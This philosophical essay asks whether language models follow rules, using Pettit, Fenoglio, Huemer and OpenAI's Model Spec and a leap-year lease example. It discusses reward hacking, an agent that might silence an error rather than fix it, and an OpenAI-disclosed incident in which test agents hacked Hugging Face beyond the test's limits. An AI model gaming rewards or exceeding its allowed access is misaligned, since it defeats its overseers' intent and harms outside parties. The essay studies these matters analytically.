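Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that training a model on preferences makes it produce what evaluators liked without giving it their reasons. He thinks no amount of such training could give it those reasons, because the system has nowhere to hold them. The training method alone can't establish this stronger claim. Training passes on only the evaluators' choices, but a network might still come to represent what the preferred answers have in common, much as a child does who hears only "yes" and "no".

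### When a grader rewards a wrong answer

Suppose a grader is asked which of two answers, 36,524 or 36,525, is the number of days in a lease that runs from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2126. She multiplies 365.25 by 100, gets 36,525 and prefers that answer. It is wrong because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and 2100 is not. The lease therefore includes 24 leap days, one fewer than if every fourth year were a leap year.

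The grader's mistake is an everyday version of quaddition. From 1901 to 2099, the calendar rule gives the same leap years as the simpler rule "every fourth year", so nobody alive today has lived through a year where the two differ. If other graders make the same mistake, training will move the model towards the simpler rule, which will raise its reward but make its answers about long leases worse.

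If the right answer were whatever people reward, 36,525 would be right. Response-dependence accounts avoid this result by counting only the judgements people would make under favourable conditions. The grader had relied on too narrow a range of years, and she would change her mind if someone showed her a calendar for 2100. So would other competent people. On a response-dependence account, 36,524 was therefore already the right answer when she rejected it, but the training program uses only the choice she actually made.

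A company can give graders calendars, more time and expert colleagues to bring their actual judgements closer to those they would make without hindrances. This removes only the hindrances somebody has thought of, whereas Pettit's account also discounts those nobody has noticed yet. The reward model may add its own mistakes, such as favouring a long answer when any grader would have preferred the short one.

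Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Fenoglio compares this to metal fatigue in an aircraft, which is a real fault in something that wants nothing. We can explain the mistake about the lease without supposing that the model wants to cheat. But it is more doubtful that such systems want nothing at all, since Pettit credits even his simple robot with a goal.

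### Sensitivity to a pattern and attention to it

In his 2023 chapter, Pettit discusses an air conditioner, a pigeon and a robot, but not language models, so applying his conditions to these models extends his account.

He first requires that a rule-follower be sensitive to a pattern and extend it to new cases. Language models plainly do this, but so do much simpler programs. In *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026) present a program that generates the next dataset in a series. The program summarises each dataset by statistics, such as its size and how its points cluster, and looks for a new dataset that continues the trend in these statistics while staying close to their average. They describe rule-following, as Wittgenstein did, in terms of practice and correction, but their program has access only to the earlier datasets. It selects a continuation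 using the extrapolation and averaging methods they built into it, and nobody in a shared practice corrects its output.

Pettit also requires attention to the pattern itself, which the pigeon lacks. When he says that people control their responses *consciously*, he means that they take the property as a target, and he argues for this without mentioning how having a target feels. A pigeon may feel hungry without thinking of triangularity, and a system without feelings might still be able to single out a property, reason about it and look for instances of it. So we can ask whether a language model has conscious control in Pettit's sense without settling whether it has experiences.

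A language model can discuss leap years in general, whereas a pigeon cannot discuss triangles. It is less clear how closely a model's statements about a rule are connected to the process that produces its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. But Fenoglio also reports research from 2025 in which models given extra training to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked. In another study from that year, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's processing and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. He found a limited and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness.

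Fenoglio replies that these experiments show only causal connections between a model's states and its reports, not that the model has made a commitment others can challenge. That may be so, but a creature can attend to a pattern before it has any commitments, as Pettit's humanoids do when they plan a hunt. If the same representation of leap years affects both what a model says about them and how it counts days, the pattern is to some extent represented *for* the model, not only in it.

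### Recognising a mistake and trying to avoid one

Pettit's rule-followers know that they may fail, and they try not to. The phrase "I could be wrong" in a model's output is weak evidence of this, because the model could have learned the phrase from people's writing without it affecting what the model does next. The behaviour of *agents*, language models that work through a task in steps and use other software, is better evidence.

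Suppose an agent answers that the lease lasts 36,525 days and then starts drawing up a payment schedule. The calendar software rejects 29 February 2100. The agent looks up the rule for leap years, counts again and changes its answer to 36,524. This is much like biting into what you took for a tomato and tasting pepper. If the agent would reliably check in such cases, it has something like Pettit's standby control.

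The same model might have no such control when it has to answer immediately, without software or a chance to look again. A person forced to blurt out an answer is in a similar position, though she can usually reconsider afterwards. So we may not be able to tell from a model's weights alone whether it is following a rule. We may also need to know what it can do when something seems wrong.

It is still unclear what the agent is trying to get right. It may be trying to find the number of days in February 2100, or only to get rid of the error message, which it could also do by leaving that month out of the schedule. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why the difference matters. During a test, an AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fenoglio, the models involved were pursuing a narrow benchmark objective and combined several unforeseen exploits,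 going beyond the limits of the test before human monitors intervened. They evidently worked to reach the objective, but the incident gives no reason to think they were trying to do what the people running the test wanted.

Fenoglio concludes that the system had no goal of its own, because people had set the objective. But Pettit credits his robot with a goal even though engineers built it to have one, and by that standard agents have goals too. The robot lacks the further aim of getting its *judgements* right. An agent that counts the days of a lease again seems to have this aim, at least during the task. We could be more confident if we had also seen it reject an easier way to silence the error message.

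### Correction in one direction and in both

When two of Pettit's humanoids disagree about a tigroo, either may turn out to be wrong. Preference training has no equivalent. The grader who chose 36,525 did not ask whether the other answer might show that she was mistaken, and the model could not contest her choice. A program that adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward is more like the person who fed the pigeon than like the teachers in Pettit's genealogy.

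Correction can go both ways in a conversation, however. If a solicitor insists that the lease lasts 36,525 days, a model can point out that 2100 is not a leap year, and she can look this up and admit her mistake. At other times she may be right. To be useful for correction, the model has to keep its answer when it has the better evidence, like the hunter who saw the animal close up, and change it when it doesn't. If it gave in to every objection, she would learn nothing from its agreement. Training on preferences may make a model more likely to give in, since graders can easily prefer answers that agree with them.

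Fenoglio thinks that communication between people and language models is asymmetric however well the models perform. In his view, only people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable for what happens, and a model's output has no practical standing until somebody takes it up. He holds that undertaking a commitment means occupying a *position* in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. On this account, no behaviour could show that a system occupies such a position, and he says he intends this consequence.

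Not all of these points bear on rule-following. The solicitor decides whether to accept the model's correction, but she would do the same with a colleague's, and her decision does not change the number of days. Nor does following a rule require answering for one's mistakes. If a trainee miscounts the days, her firm may have to compensate the client, but the trainee was still trying to follow the calendar rule. Fenoglio has a better case when he stresses challenge and sanction. The trainee will normally mind that her colleagues trust her less, and will take more care next time. A company can retrain a model that makes the same mistake, but it is not obvious that the model has anything to lose.

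Defining rule-following by position also seems to make "rule-follower" an honorary title, as Pettit complained of Kripke's Wittgenstein, because a community could change a system's position without changing how the system controls its answers. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack. He denies only that a machine could acquire it just by becoming more capable.

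### Could a machine be one of "us"?

Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, argues that people can follow rules only in a group whose members commit to shared rules and think of themselves as "we". They continually adjust their behaviour to one another's, mostly without noticing. A language has no referee, so any competent speaker can point out a mistake, and a mistake that catches on can become the rule. Bees perform a complex dance to tell one another where food is, but as far as Huemer can see, they do not correct a bee that gets the dance wrong.

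He adds that a rule-follower must be able to see that a move that is correct within a practice may be wrong for the situation, and to break the rule on purpose. Suppose the lease defines a year as 365.25 days. Then 36,524 is still correct by the calendar, but the solicitor needs 36,525. A model that read the lease, gave her that figure and explained why would be doing something Huemer's bees cannot do.

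Huemer's other requirement, that a rule-follower be committed to the rule, is harder to test. Someone who is committed cares about getting it right, keeps trying after a failure and wants to stay in line with the rest of the group. Huemer quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn", by which Haugeland meant, for example, that a chess program doesn't care whether it wins. Agents do keep trying, but the Hugging Face incident shows that an agent can persist while being indifferent to what other people want. Huemer admits that it is difficult to tell from outside whether an organism is committed to a rule or merely displays a pattern, especially if it is very unlike us. This is a reason not to take a model's friendly talk of "we" as proof of commitment, and equally a reason not to be certain that commitment is absent. Huemer doesn't rule out that a future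 computer could play chess in the full sense.

In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) are more willing to accept that a machine could learn what symbols mean. They regard a symbol as the expression of a social norm, and think a machine could learn its meaning by using it in a community whose members may be people or other machines. The machine would need goals to make some experiences more relevant than others, but they allow that somebody could design these goals. They also argue that if a property depends only on how a system is organised, what the system is made of should not matter, and they use an artificial heart to illustrate this. In their main example, someone simulates, in every causal detail, a person who speaks English and Chinese. They think such a simulation could understand both languages.

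This is a good argument that artificial systems *could* take part in a practice, but it does not show that existing ones do, since a perfect copy of a bilingual speaker is very different from a network that has learned from text and graders' choices. Nunes and Antunes complain that people describe language models as understanding language without examining how the models differ from us. They contrast the machine they have in mind with Shakey, an early robot that could plan its movements but whose programmers had specified what all its symbols referred to. Nobody has specified this for a language model's symbols. An agent that learns how leases work by dealing with solicitors and calendar software would come closer still to the machine they describe.

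Machines might also form a community without us. Fenoglio cites a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which conventions emerged among interacting language models. He denies that these are norms until people take them up. Pettit's account suggests a different reason for doubt, since agreement alone is not enough for a rule. His humanoids mostly agree about tigroos before they have any idea of error. It matters whether the other models treat a model that departs from the convention as *mistaken*, and whether that model then looks for what misled it. If it only drifts back to the majority, the group has a regularity but not yet a rule in Pettit's sense.

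### Applying Itkonen's test

Itkonen defines common knowledge between people as having three levels, but the definition can also be tried on a person and a language model. For example, a woman who types a question in English knows the rule that the definite article precedes the noun. She expects the model to know the rule too, and to expect her to know it, which is why she doesn't begin by explaining English grammar. Like Itkonen's customer at the bank, she is also *entitled* to these expectations, since people can now reasonably expect this much of a chatbot.

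It is less certain what the model knows. If the woman types "man the came in", the model will probably treat this as a slip and answer as if she had written "the man came in". It seems to assume that she knows the rule and is trying to follow it. But someone who doubts that the model knows anything will say it has only learned how people respond to slips. Itkonen's definition cannot settle this dispute, because it uses "knows" at every level.

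Even if the model passes, it may not belong to the community whose knowledge makes the rule what it is. A scholar of Latin today knows Latin grammar and can correct her students, but the rules of classical Latin do not depend on her. Language models are in much the same position with English. If they all began to put the article after the noun, they would be wrong. They could still help to change the language, because people may pick up a new usage from them. On Itkonen's account, the new usage would become correct once English speakers commonly knew it to be correct. His definition leaves open whether models could ever count among those speakers, since it takes for granted who belongs to the community.

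Itkonen's argument about memory raises a related difficulty, because a model that checks an answer only by repeating its reasoning relies on the same weights that produced the answer. But the calendar software in the lease example does not depend on those weights, and it revealed the mistake without anyone's help, as the cube does for Blackburn's islander.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec can settle

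OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. The document is a good test of what an authority can determine by stating it.

Some matters are OpenAI's to decide. Suppose a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should order the cake if she says she is overriding her earlier instruction, and otherwise check with her first. Mowshowitz would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. He and OpenAI are choosing between two workable rules, so neither is mistaken about some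 earlier fact. The football authorities could similarly decide that half the ball over the line is enough for a goal.

OpenAI also uses words whose meaning it did not decide, such as "honest". If it approved a flattering lie as an honest answer, the answer would still be a lie. Its verdict might be final within the company, but as Hart argued about the scorer, a final ruling can still be wrong. Similarly, OpenAI could not make the lease last 36,525 days by writing that number into the Spec.

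A model cannot always find out what the Spec requires by reading more of it either. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and a passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies this to the Spec itself. The Spec includes worked examples to help, but Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new ones have "overdetermined answers", meaning that so many considerations support each answer that the example gives little guidance in hard cases. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model has access to an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask about the allergy before ordering. This answer fits rules about danger, private information and uncertain evidence, and the example doesn't show which would prevail if they conflicted. This is the old problem that finite examples fit more than one rule, and OpenAI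 has to rely on training to give its models the right inclination.

One distinction in the Spec resembles the difference between the grader's choice and her judgement in favourable conditions. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, as well as what the user would approve of immediately. For example, someone about to send an angry email may later regret it. But OpenAI adds that a model must not treat its prediction of what a user would decide as a decision the user has made.

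This restriction makes sense because what people *would* say does not have the same authority over every question. The solicitor's lease lasts 36,524 days even if she never checks, and the judgement she would make after checking is good evidence of that. Whether to send the email is up to the user, so her actual decision counts, just as a group's actual acceptance counts in Hindriks's example of money. The same goes for what matters to a person choosing a job. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier wish for predictable hours, but only if it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

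The Spec also allows models and people to correct each other, though not on equal terms. OpenAI wants its models to point out disagreements and signs that human oversight is failing, but also to support people who try to correct them or shut them down. A model may therefore give people evidence that they are wrong, but they still decide what to do. The public has a somewhat similar relationship with OpenAI. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people about how models should behave and adopted some changes where their views differed from the Spec, but it made the final decisions.

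Stating a rule does not make a model follow it. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Even a perfect score would show only that a model had acted in accord with the Spec in the cases tested. There would be better evidence that the Spec guided the model if it departed from the Spec and then corrected its mistake, even though no grader had noticed.
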